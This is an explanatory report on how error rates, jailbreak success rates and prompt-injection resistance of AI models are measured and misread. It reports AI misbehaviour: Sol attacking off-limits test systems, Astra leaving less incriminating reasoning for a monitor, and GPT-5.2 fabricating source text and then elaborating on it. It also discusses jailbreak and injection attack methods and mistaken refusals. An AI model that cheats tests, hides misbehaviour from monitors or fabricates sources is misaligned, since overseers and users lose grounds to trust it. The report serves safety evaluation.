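Reports of improvements on flagged conversations often omit the error rates themselves. eWeek's *GPT-5.3 Instant Arrives* reports that hallucinations fell by 22.5% with search and 9.6% without. Peters's *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* reports that the next version made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on flagged conversations. Compounding the 22.5% and 37.3% reductions suggests that errors have roughly halved, but this is valid only if both tests used the same conversations, settings and unit. If OpenAI collected new failures for each release, some of the bias in favour of the newer model would be counted twice.

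### Replaying past traffic

A company can also estimate a new model's error rate before release by running it on a representative sample of old conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version of this method, called deployment simulation. OpenAI takes conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details, keeps everything up to a certain point, and has the new model write the next reply. A judge model then labels the new replies, which gives an estimated rate for each kind of failure.

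Real conversations cover situations that test writers might not think of, and they look less like tests to the model. Their main advantage for measurement is that a sample of them can have the same mix of easy and difficult requests as production traffic.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) uses recent conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking to estimate that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's replies would comply with OpenAI's harassment policy, which leaves about 1 violation in 2,100 replies. The estimate doesn't account for ChatGPT's other safeguards, so OpenAI expects the violation rate in the product to be lower.

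Measuring such rare failures takes a lot of data. At this rate, a perfect judge would find about 47 violations in a random sample of 100,000 replies, and chance alone would give the estimate a margin of error of nearly 30% either way. A sample of that size would therefore be too small to justify the four decimal places.

The Decoder reports that in tests with GPT-5 models, the simulation predicted error trends correctly 92% of the time. According to gmagazine, the median estimate was off by a factor of 1.5, and half of the estimates were further off. With an error of that size, a predicted rate of 1% would mean a real rate of about 0.67% or 1.5%. The simulation is therefore accurate enough to detect a tenfold increase before release, but not to show that a new model is 10% better than the last.

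The method has several limits:

- Traffic changes. People might ask about an election one month and tax returns the next, and a more capable model may attract harder requests.
- The new model continues a conversation that the old model helped to write. If it would have answered the first question differently, the user might never have asked the second. The simulation also can't show how the new model's own mistakes build up over several replies.
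- OpenAI says it is hard to recreate everything the original model had access to. Web pages may have changed, and a user's files or connected apps may be missing.
- The judge may catch failures more easily in one model than in another.

The last limit could affect Astra's results. When OpenAI simulated Astra's use in its coding tool, the judge flagged about 53% fewer cases of more serious misbehaviour than for Sol. The judge decided by reading the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Some of the drop may therefore come from the judge missing more of Astra's misbehaviour.

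Outsiders can try the method on public conversations. Gmagazine reports that OpenAI used 100,000 conversations from WildChat and that the estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when it used recent production data. The estimates still showed which of two models was better more often than chance would. An independent tester could therefore produce a rough estimate without private logs, though it would be less accurate than the company's own.

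OpenAI has mainly used deployment simulation to estimate rates of forbidden content, deception and misbehaviour by coding agents. To estimate a general hallucination rate, the judge would have to check the facts in each reply, which is also the hard part of the earlier production-like tests.

### Complaints and incident lists

In a post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-5.2 Fabricated Text After Claiming Direct Source Access (Reliability / Trust Regression)*, a user complains that GPT-5.2 claimed to be reading a document but produced text that wasn't in it. When questioned, it elaborated instead of admitting the problem. If the account is accurate, it shows that this failure can happen, but not how often, because the post doesn't cover the conversations in which the assistant read a document correctly.

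Lists of court filings with invented citations have the same limitation. Each confirmed case is strong evidence of a serious error, but a list only contains the errors that a lawyer failed to catch and that someone else noticed and reported. Its length depends on four quantities:

listed cases = requests × error rate × share that reach a filing × share that someone reports

Suppose lawyers make 1 million requests for case law in a year, and 5% of the replies contain an invented citation. If 2% of those end up in a filing and someone reports half of them, the list grows by 500 cases. If the number of requests triples the next year, the list grows by 750 cases even though the error rate has halved to 2.5%. The count could also rise because judges start checking citations more carefully, or fall because lawyers check them before filing.

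These lists don't allow a fair comparison between products either. A popular assistant can cause more reported cases than a less reliable one that few lawyers use, and the court record may not name the assistant or its version. A developer could divide the complaints it receives by the number of replies its product gives, but this would be a rate of complaints, not errors, and it would rise if the developer made its feedback button easier to find.

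## What a jailbreak success rate measures

A random sample of ordinary conversations would probably contain few jailbreaks, so testers produce them on purpose. They write a list of harmful goals, try to get the assistant's help with each one, and publish the attack success rate, which is the share of goals that a judge counts as achieved within a stated number of attempts.

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that an attack success rate is normally the share of goals for which at least one attempt works, even though the name suggests a share of attacks. Suppose a tester makes 50 attempts at each of 100 goals, succeeding exactly once on 80 goals and never on the other 20. The attack success rate is 80%, although only 80 of the 5,000 attempts (1.6%) succeeded.

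### Jailbreaks and similar failures

Testers also measure three other failures that readers can mistake for jailbreaks:

- A plain harmful request asks for forbidden help outright, without any attempt to get around the rules. The share of these that an assistant answers is the baseline for a jailbreak test. If it answers 30% of plain requests and 35% of jailbreak attempts, the jailbreak adds little.
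- A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that the assistant reads, such as a web page. The user has done nothing wrong and may be the victim, for example if the assistant sends their files to a stranger.
- A mistaken refusal is a failure in the other direction. The assistant might refuse to tell a nurse the maximum safe dose of a painkiller.

An assistant that refuses every request has an attack success rate of 0%, just as one that never answers has a hallucination rate of 0%. A low rate is therefore impressive only if the assistant also answers harmless requests.

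### What fixes the target quantity

In the framework of Chouldechova and colleagues, three choices determine the true rate that a jailbreak test is meant to estimate:

- The success criterion defines which replies count as forbidden help.
- The distribution of goals describes what attackers want and how often they want it.
- The conditions cover the attacker's knowledge, resources and access to the model, as well as the system's settings.

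In practice, the test replaces the success criterion with a judge, the distribution of goals with a list of requests, and the conditions with a written procedure. The tester also needs a rule for combining several attempts at a goal into one result.

For example, a company might want to know how often a person without special skills could get its chatbot to help with fraud, as the company's own policy defines it, within ten tries. If the attackers are experts or get 100 tries, the rate measures something different, even if it is published under the same name.

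Two attack success rates are comparable if the quantities they are meant to measure are comparable and each rate validly measures its own quantity. The tests don't have to be identical. For example, a tester comparing how an assistant handles toxic speech in English and French needs one definition of toxic speech but different requests in each language.

Test conditions that sound like technical details can greatly change a jailbreak success rate. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) cites research on 12 jailbreak defences, most of which originally had reported attack success rates near zero. When attackers adapted their methods to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

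### The attempt budget

The formula for errors in a long reply also applies to repeated tries at one goal. If each try independently succeeds with probability p, then

chance of at least one success in N tries = 1 − (1 − p)^N

| Chance per try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 392 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 32% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 86% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 98% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | Over 99.9% |

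The last column uses 392 tries to match a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues reanalysed. That study tested two jailbreak methods on Llama 2 13B Chat, an older model from Meta. It reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival, and concluded that its own was more effective. But it collected 392 replies to each request with its own method and counted a success if the most promising one passed the judge, while the rival method got only one reply per request.

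The 89% estimates how often at least one of 392 replies succeeds, while the 31% estimates how often a single reply does. The study's method may still be better, but these figures can't show that. A fairer comparison would have given the rival method 392 tries too.

Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how much an attacker could achieve by repetition alone. Another study had tested 17 jailbreak methods using roughly 50 tries per request, but its baseline was a single try at each plain request. For Llama 2 7B Chat, that baseline was 31%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the model the same 160 plain requests 50 times each, their judge rated at least one reply a success for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 methods had reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%.

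The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and the 88% aren't directly comparable. Some of the 160 requests were harmless, like the one about dating apps, so the 83% overstates how easily people could misuse the model. But the experiment shows that plain repetition is a strong baseline. Researchers who propose a new jailbreak method should show that it beats repetition with the same number of tries.

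### How success rates grow with more tries

The formula above applies to one goal. For a list of goals, the attack success rate also depends on how the chance of success varies between goals. Suppose attacks on assistants A and B both succeed in 1% of single tries on average. For A, every goal has a 1% chance. For B, one goal in 100 always succeeds and the others never do. With 392 tries per goal, A's attack success rate is 98% and B's is still 1%.

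Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this with Llama 2 13B Chat. The single-try success rate stayed at about 20% in most configurations they tested. The rate over 49 tries was higher in configurations where fewer requests had almost no chance of success.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this variation to forecast success rates. It assumes that the chance of success per try varies between goals according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Under this assumption, when the number of tries N is large, the share of goals that attackers have not yet achieved shrinks in proportion to N^(−α). The exponent α is small when many goals have almost no chance of success on each try.

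Suppose attackers achieve 60% of goals within 100 tries. If α is 0.4, allowing 1,000 tries would multiply the remaining 40% by 10^(−0.4), or about 0.4. About 16% of goals would then remain unachieved, so the success rate would rise to about 84%. If α is 0.1, it would rise only to about 68%.

Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per goal to predict the success rate at 1,000 tries. Their average error was under 2 percentage points, compared with 12 points for a simpler method. Such forecasts could save testers a lot of money, but each one applies only to the goals, attack method, model and judge it was made for.

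The ranking of two jailbreak methods can depend on how many tries each one gets, because their success rates grow at different speeds. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods at equal numbers of tries and found that one method succeeded more often than another at five tries (60.5% vs. 43.5%) but less often at 100 (91.5% vs. 96.0%). Publishing the success rate at every number of tries up to the maximum would let readers see where the ranking changes.

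Testers can also enlarge the budget less visibly, by trying several methods and keeping the best one for each request. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, ran 37 methods against GPT-4o and scored the replies from 0 to 1 for how much they would help an attacker. The best single method averaged 0.74, but choosing the best method for each request gave 0.95. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers use the term "Top-1" for both calculations.

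### Tries or computing power

A success rate at a fixed budget doesn't show how hard the attacker had to work. Ehghaghi and colleagues imagine one model that complies with a harmful request immediately and another that refuses nine times and complies on the tenth try. With a budget of ten tries, the success rate is 100% for both models.

Researchers have proposed measuring the attacker's effort in computing operations, much as security engineers estimate the work needed to break into a system. By this measure, the effort needed to jailbreak a single model varied up to about fivefold between categories of harm.

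He and colleagues prefer to count calls to the model under attack. Outsiders can count these exactly, but they can only guess how much computation a closed model uses. Providers also restrict calls, by limiting the number of requests and suspending accounts. However, this count leaves out the work that some methods do on the attacker's own computer before each try, so He and colleagues report that work separately.

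Counting calls seems more useful than measuring computation for comparing commercial chatbots. The computation measure includes the attacked model's own computation, so a larger model can look harder to jailbreak even if the attack succeeds after the same number of tries.

### Requests that break no rule

The list of goals should contain only requests that the assistant ought to refuse. If models often comply with plain requests, made without a jailbreak, the list may include some that the assistant needn't refuse. In the study of 17 methods, models complied with 31% to 52% of the 160 plain requests, and with 80% to 94% in some categories, including adult content.

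One study concluded that jailbreaks got past OpenAI's ban on political activities more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues call this conclusion misleading. Many of the ten political requests they checked against OpenAI's policy only asked whether the assistant *could* do something, such as write campaign materials. An assistant that says it can, and asks for details, hasn't written any materials. One request didn't specify a political campaign, and Llama 3 took it to be about marketing.

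Harmless requests on the list can make a better assistant look worse. Suppose 30 of 100 requests are harmless. An assistant that answers only those 30 has behaved correctly, but its attack success rate is 30%. An assistant that refuses all 100, including the harmless ones, scores 0%.

Souly and colleagues found other faults in the lists of requests that researchers used. In the popular AdvBench list, 24 of the 520 requests are for bomb-making instructions, so a single weakness can count 24 times. Another list includes a question about whether the user has cancer "based on these symptoms" but doesn't give any symptoms. For their own test, StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues assembled 313 requests that leading models refused when asked plainly. They also checked that each had a factual answer that a person with internet access could write within an hour.

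Even with a good list, comparing topics within a test is risky. If an assistant has a higher attack success rate for adult content than for crime, the requests about adult content may have been milder. The comparison makes more sense if both sets are samples from real use, because it then describes how often the assistant complies with each kind of request in practice.

### Successful jailbreaks with useless answers

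The judge also has to decide what counts as help. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a jailbreak with a claimed success rate of 43% against GPT-4. The model replied, but its answers were mostly empty or incoherent. A judge that looks only for refusals would count those answers as successes.

StrongREJECT instead scores each reply for how useful it would be to an attacker:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

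Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the ratings for being specific and convincing run from 0 to 1. A reply that doesn't refuse and rates 0.25 for specific and 0.5 for convincing scores 0.375. A refusal scores 0, and so does a reply that rates 0 on both.

To test this and other graders, Souly and colleagues had five people rate each of 1,361 replies and took the median. On a scale from 0 to 1, a grader that searched for refusal phrases overstated the harm by 0.48 on average. Four graders based on AI models overstated it by between 0.15 and 0.35. StrongREJECT's version for large models and the grader from another test, HarmBench, were within about 0.01 of the human average.

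Part of the explanation is that jailbreaks tend to make answers worse. Souly and colleagues tried the 37 methods on a model whose safety training had been removed. The model was already willing to answer, so any change in quality had to come from the method's effect on its ability. They also applied the methods to harmless exam questions given to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the methods that best prevented refusals tended to lower answer quality the most. There were exceptions, and more capable models might lose less quality.

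A judge that counts any compliance measures something different from one that counts only useful help. The first measure matters to a developer checking whether its model follows the rules, while the second matters more to someone who wants to know what an attacker would gain.

### False alarms over many tries

Attacks can produce strange replies of a kind that a judge has rarely seen. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 replies from four open models, with most of the replies produced under attack. On a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four established judges were right only slightly more than half the time. One of them was HarmBench's grader, which did very well in the StrongREJECT experiment.

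The judges may still do better than chance on other kinds of reply. People labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded most obvious refusals. A judge that correctly passes 900 obvious refusals and judges half of 100 difficult replies correctly is right 95% of the time overall. But the attack success rate depends on the replies a judge flags, so its mistakes on the difficult ones can still badly distort the result.

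Useless answers cannot explain the false alarms either, because the people labelling the replies were told to count a reply as harmful if it complied, even if its instructions would not work.

False alarms raise the measured success rate more when a tester makes repeated tries, because a goal normally counts as achieved as soon as the judge flags one reply. The table of attempt budgets also applies to false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags 0.5% of refusals, an assistant that always refuses would have a measured attack success rate of 5% with 10 tries per goal and 86% with 392. These figures assume that false alarms are independent, and the rate will be lower if the judge keeps making the same mistake on the same few goals.

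*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports one comparison in which the method that relied on many tries had the highest measured success rate, but the lowest after a correction for false alarms. The correction multiplies the measured rate by the share of flagged replies that people confirmed as harmful. If a judge flags a reply for 80% of goals and people confirm 40% of the flagged replies, the corrected rate is 32%. The corrected rate is only a rough estimate, because it ignores harmful replies that the judge missed, and a goal with several flagged replies has more than one chance of including a real success.

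The paper recommends collecting several flagged replies for each goal instead of stopping at the first. Adding more judges is less reliable, because on some requests almost all the judges gave the same wrong verdict.

Some judges do considerably better. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) compares the verdicts of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini with human labels and reports an agreement of 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge wrongly flagged 5% of harmless responses and missed 23% of harmful ones. The sample did not come from the paper's final set of attacks, so the judge's accuracy on those could differ. Even with a 5% false-alarm rate, an assistant that always refuses would have a measured success rate of about 40% if each attack gets ten independent tries and one flagged response counts as a success.

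### Two equally safe systems with different scores

In the example by Chouldechova and colleagues, a judge is equally accurate on two equally safe systems but scores them differently. The following error rates would produce that result, with 1,000 single tries at each system:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 500 | 500 |
| Real successes that the judge catches | 380 (76%) | 450 (90%) |
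| Safe replies that the judge wrongly flags | 80 (16%) | 150 (30%) |
| Measured attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

The judge is right about 800 of the 1,000 replies from each system, but overall accuracy doesn't distinguish misses from false alarms.

A judge's accuracy varies with the model it is grading. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that HarmBench's grader was right about 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to plain harmful requests and about 58% of a larger Gemma model's replies.

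Changing the judge can reverse the ranking of two models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a judge based on fixed rules gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while an AI judge gave 64% and 36%, respectively. The reversal alone doesn't show which judge was right, but a reader who saw only one set of rates would have no reason to doubt the ranking.

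Reply length may matter too. Another study they cite found that measured success rates fell when models wrote longer replies. Adding text to a harmful answer rarely makes it harmless, so the judge probably made more mistakes on long replies.

Chouldechova and colleagues, like Fiedler, recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each system, and say this may also be necessary for each attack method. For example, a method that often produces garbled replies may cause more false alarms than one that produces fluent replies. Without these measurements, a modest difference between two systems' success rates is weak evidence that one is safer.

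### What jailbreak tests can show without a comparable rate

Many jailbreak tests don't need a rate. In red teaming, people or AI models attack a system to find its weaknesses, and a single success proves that a weakness exists, provided someone has checked that the reply breaks the rules. The choice of goals and the number of tries don't affect the proof. An engineer can start fixing the weakness without knowing whether the attack works once in 10 tries or once in 10,000. Chouldechova and colleagues explicitly exempt this use from their criticism. A failed search proves much less, since the attackers may not have thought of the right approach.

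Developers can also use a fixed procedure to track one system over time, even if the absolute rates are wrong. Suppose a developer tests every version of its assistant with the same goals, attackers, number of attempts and judge, and the attack success rate drops from 40% to 25%. If a few of the goals are harmless requests that both versions answer, they would add about the same amount to both rates, so the drop would still be reasonable evidence of improvement against those attacks.

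But repeating the procedure isn't always enough. If the developer has trained the new version on the test's requests, the rate can fall without the assistant becoming safer on other requests. Attacks designed for the old version may work less well on any new one, as OpenAI acknowledges about its own tests. The new version might also phrase its refusals differently, which could change how often the judge misclassifies them.

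To reduce these problems, the developer can keep some goals secret from the people who train the model, give attackers the same budget to adapt to each version, and have people recheck a sample of replies every time. The developer can also save the result of every attempt, so that another researcher could recalculate the rate for fewer attempts or a different judge without rerunning the whole test. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the published code.

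## From a jailbreak rate to the risk of a deployed assistant

A developer can use an attack success rate to check whether its assistant is improving, but the rate is a poor guide to how much harm people could do with the product, mainly because attackers choose their methods. Suppose a tester tries 200 attack prompts on an assistant, and two always work while the rest never do. The average success rate is 1%, but anyone who knows one of the two working prompts succeeds every time. If that person posts the prompt online, anyone who copies it will succeed too. Blocking one of the two prompts halves the average to 0.5%, but makes no difference to attackers who know the other one.

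Averages work better for hallucinations, because most users aren't looking for the questions that an assistant gets wrong.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

The simplest jailbreak test applies the same fixed set of attacks to every model, which takes few resources. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, does this in its AILuminate Jailbreak benchmark. It first rates a system's safety on harmful requests made without a jailbreak. It then applies publicly known jailbreaks, marks the replies by the same rules, and reports the drop in the safety score, called the Resilience Gap. All 39 models tested scored lower with jailbreaks than without them.

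A system with a small gap can still be unsafe. A system that replies safely to 60% of plain requests and to 55% under attack has a gap of 5 points. One that drops from 98% to 85% has a gap of 13 points but is much safer in both conditions. Readers can't yet use MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* to choose a product, because it doesn't name the systems. In mid-2026, MLCommons still described it as a draft release.

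Real attackers can read a refusal and try something else, which a test with a fixed set of prompts doesn't capture. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, compared attack success rates for single messages with rates for longer conversations. The difference ranged from −34.74 percentage points for Amazon's Nova Lite to +55.25 for Gemini 3 Pro, so readers can't infer one rate from the other.

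The measured jailbreak rate also depends on the attacker's skill. OpenAI has trained an AI model called GPT-Red to attack its other models. The Decoder reports that GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers.

### GPT-6 Astra's jailbreak tests

OpenAI tested Astra against both fixed and adaptive attacks. Half of the fixed prompts in each category came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. This helps to show whether Astra has become more robust in general or has only learned to recognise the attackers it was trained against.

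| Category | Refused by GPT-5.6 Sol | Refused by Astra | 95% interval for Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 95.6–98.7% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 96.8–99.5% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 92.5–96.8% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 96.9–99.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 88.4–94.4% |

The improvement is far too large to be chance, though the prompts put Sol at a disadvantage because attackers wrote them to beat earlier models. The published rates also combine the two halves of the set. In cybersecurity, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the attacks. If all of those came from the held-out attacker, that attacker's success rate would be 17%. Separate rates would show how well the training carries over to unfamiliar attackers.

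In the multi-turn tests, the attackers could probe Astra, read its answers and change their strategy. OpenAI didn't use these attackers in training and says they were quite different from the ones it did use. A reply counts as unsafe if it could meaningfully help with a harmful request. OpenAI reports the worst case over n attempts, so Astra passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n.

Astra did better than earlier models on this test too. The worst-case score is closer than the fixed-set average to what a persistent attacker would experience.

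### The filters around the model

OpenAI ran these jailbreak tests with its production safeguards off. In the product, classifiers (separate AI models that check conversations for dangerous content) can block a reply even when the main model fails to refuse. The 91.5% for cybersecurity in OpenAI's post about preparing Astra for release is therefore the refusal rate of the main model alone.

Multiplying the layers' failure rates gives the deployed assistant's failure rate only if the layers fail independently. For example, if the model lets 8.5% of attacks through and the filters miss 10% of harmful replies, multiplying gives 0.85%. But the true rate could be anywhere up to 8.5% if the attacks that get past the model also tend to get past the filters. OpenAI trains its biology classifiers separately from the model's own safety training to reduce this overlap, but its jailbreak rates don't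 show how much remains.

The same distinction was part of a public dispute about Claude Fable 5. After a researcher claimed to have jailbroken it, Anthropic replied that its safeguards are separate from the model, so getting past the model's refusals doesn't disable them, according to SecurityWeek. Anthropic also said that some of the researcher's examples had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. This is the company's own assessment, but anyone claiming to have jailbroken a product does need evidence that the product itself gave harmful help.

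OpenAI tested Astra together with its safeguards, but mainly to find weaknesses rather than to estimate a rate. Four private red-teaming organisations could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked them, but found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's internal attackers could also see the model's written reasoning and the safeguard policies, and they found new jailbreaks that produced help with cyberattacks. OpenAI says it has put mitigations in place for these.

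### Two prompt-injection rates for one model

OpenAI reports separate results for prompt injection. On its internal test of instructions hidden in material the assistant reads, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks per query, up from 96.23% for Sol. Gray Swan, an AI security company, estimated that attackers would succeed against Astra within 15 attempts in 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for Sol. (The 8.5% of cybersecurity jailbreaks that Astra failed to refuse is a coincidence.)

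Gray Swan selected its 1,810 attacks from public competitions. A paper by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government institutes, describes a large competition of this kind. The selected attacks are meant to make an assistant steal or destroy data, for example, or spend money without permission. For each harmful behaviour, Gray Swan estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, then averaged these chances.

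The internal rate is an average over single queries, so a reader might try to convert it with the formula for repeated tries:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed per query, OpenAI's test | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Conversion to 15 independent tries | 44% | 3% |
| Gray Swan's estimate for 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |

The conversion is too high for Sol and too low for Astra, so no single correction factor could fix it. The two tests use different attacks and scenarios, and some scenarios are probably much easier to attack than others. OpenAI also says the version Gray Swan tested had safeguards enabled, but doesn't say whether the version in the internal test did. Both results can be correct for the same model because they estimate different quantities.

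The two tests also show different amounts of improvement. Astra's failure rate was about one eighteenth of Sol's on the internal test but nearly a third of Sol's on Gray Swan's. One possible reason is that OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red and also used GPT-Red's attacks in the internal test. Gray Swan's result is probably better evidence of how Astra would perform against unfamiliar attackers, although Gray Swan's test also includes only a selection of possible attacks.

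Neither rate is the chance that an ordinary user's assistant gets hijacked. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* makes this point about Sol's 3.77%, which measures successful attacks in OpenAI's test environments. To estimate that chance, a reader would also need to know how often assistants come across hidden instructions and who wrote them.

### How much effort a jailbreak takes

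A useful answer to one forbidden request may not help an attacker much. OpenAI expects that a person trying to cause severe biological harm would need repeated, tailored help with several steps. Suppose a harmful project needs help with ten separate problems, and the attacker gets one try at each. A jailbreak that works 20% of the time would succeed on all ten in about one in ten million projects, while one that works 90% of the time would do so in 35%.

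Testers call a jailbreak universal if it works across a range of harmful requests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts need to find one. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, AISI said it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. But for biological misuse, finding one took 40 times as much expert effort on one model as on another released six months earlier. The UK government describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours.

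In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's findings, Davies attributes the improvement to companies' investment in safeguards such as classifiers. He doesn't think models become harder to jailbreak just by becoming more capable. Robustness also varies greatly between companies and between subjects, so a model with strong protection against biological misuse may be much easier to jailbreak for other purposes.

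In a later test of a newer model, GPT-5.5, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. According to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's account, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing up to launch, some within hours, but its testers had extensive access that ordinary users don't have.

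*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures effort in money. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold between models. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to break than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. This is consistent with AISI's results for GPT-5.6, because AISI's experts had special access and OpenAI may have fixed the jailbreaks they found before FAR.AI ran its tests in July.

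The effort an attack takes can be more informative than its success rate because effort suggests who could carry it out. An attack that needs several hours of expert work will put off most casual users, but a low success rate per try may not stop an amateur who keeps trying.

An estimate of effort based on one or two searches is very uncertain, because an expert might get lucky or get stuck. It also measures the cost of finding a jailbreak, which is a poor guide to the cost of copying one. If someone spends $14,000 finding a jailbreak and 1,000 people use it, the cost is $14 per person.

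### How severe a successful jailbreak is

An attack success rate can count a jailbreak that produces an insult the same as one that produces a working cyberattack. Anthropic has drafted a scale for cyber jailbreaks that runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the last. The score adds up four ratings:

- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
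- how many different offensive tasks it works on
- how little effort and skill it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it

A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new scores 0, whatever its other ratings are. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when other tools could not yet find the flaw. Today the same model behaviour would score 0 because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

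Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Critical is the top level, so the statement doesn't rule out jailbreaks one level below. The result also depends on how Anthropic classifies what testers find. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, spent about 74 hours attacking the model's cyber safeguards and reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic concluded that its policy allowed the help Fable 5.1 had given. In four of the 11 cases, the testers got a working exploit, but only after a weaker model had supplied essential parts. The number of successes could therefore be 0, 4 or 11, depending on the definition.

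A single severe jailbreak can matter more than a low success rate. The US government restricted access to Fable 5 in June 2026, within days of its release, because of one cybersecurity jailbreak, and lifted the restrictions at the end of the month (AI Safety Newsletter, *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*).

Publishing the number of failures at each severity level would be more useful than publishing an estimate of total harm, because readers could apply their own weights. Estimating total harm means multiplying the number of failures at each level by the harm each one does, then adding the results. If one assistant has 10,000 failures a year that each do 1 unit of harm, and another has 10 that each do 10,000 units, the second does ten times as much harm with a thousandth of the failures. But nobody has good data on the harm from rare, severe failures, so the total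 would depend mostly on a guess.

### What zero observed failures proves

Gray Swan also ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1. It got useful information for none of 100 harmful queries and for 2 of 100 dual-use ones, which have both harmless and harmful uses. As with the election audit that found no errors, the true rate behind the zero could be higher, and a simple formula limits how much higher. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

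(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 0 failures in 100 trials, the upper bound is about 3%. For the 2 failures among the dual-use queries, an exact calculation gives about 6%.

The bound applies only to the population the trials came from. If Gray Swan's queries were a random sample of some larger set, the true rate for that set, with that attacker and those safeguards, is probably below 3%. A better attacker might have a much higher success rate.

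The trials also have to be independent. Trajectory Labs sent more than 6,500 requests. The formula would give an upper bound of about 0.05% (3/6,500), but it doesn't apply because the testers refined their requests by hand as they went. 10a Labs, another firm, sent more than 6,700 prompts without getting anything it could turn into a weapon. Both results are evidence that the safeguards are hard to beat, but neither gives an upper bound on a failure rate.

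In an OpenAI test with very difficult hacking tasks, Sol tried to cheat by attacking off-limits parts of the test system in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did. OpenAI likewise warns that Astra's zero doesn't show that it would respect every boundary in real use.

### A very low rate at a billion messages

Suppose an assistant receives a billion messages a day, and 1 in 10,000 is a request for seriously harmful help. That makes 100,000 harmful requests a day. If the safeguards fail on 0.1% of them, the assistant gives harmful help 100 times a day, or once per 10 million messages.

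A tester who sampled ordinary messages at random would need about 30 million of them, without a single failure, to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10 million. A test of 1,000 random messages with no failures would only show that the rate is below about 0.3%, which would allow up to 3 million failures a day at a billion messages a day. Testing harmful requests directly takes far fewer messages, since 3,000 independent requests without a failure would show a failure rate below 0.1% on such requests. But the tester would then need to know how common these requests are and what they look like.

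Now suppose someone publishes a universal jailbreak that works 90% of the time, and people use it for 1,000 of the 100,000 harmful requests. Those 1,000 requests produce about 900 failures, and the other 99,000 produce 99. The daily total rises tenfold to about 1,000, although the model hasn't changed and the other 99% of requests succeed no more often than before. Nobody could have predicted this increase from the average failure rate measured the day before.

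Even then, only one message in a million leads to harmful help. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the 1,000 replies contain. Crude jokes hardly matter, but a single reply that enables a serious attack could matter a great deal.

### Mistaken refusals

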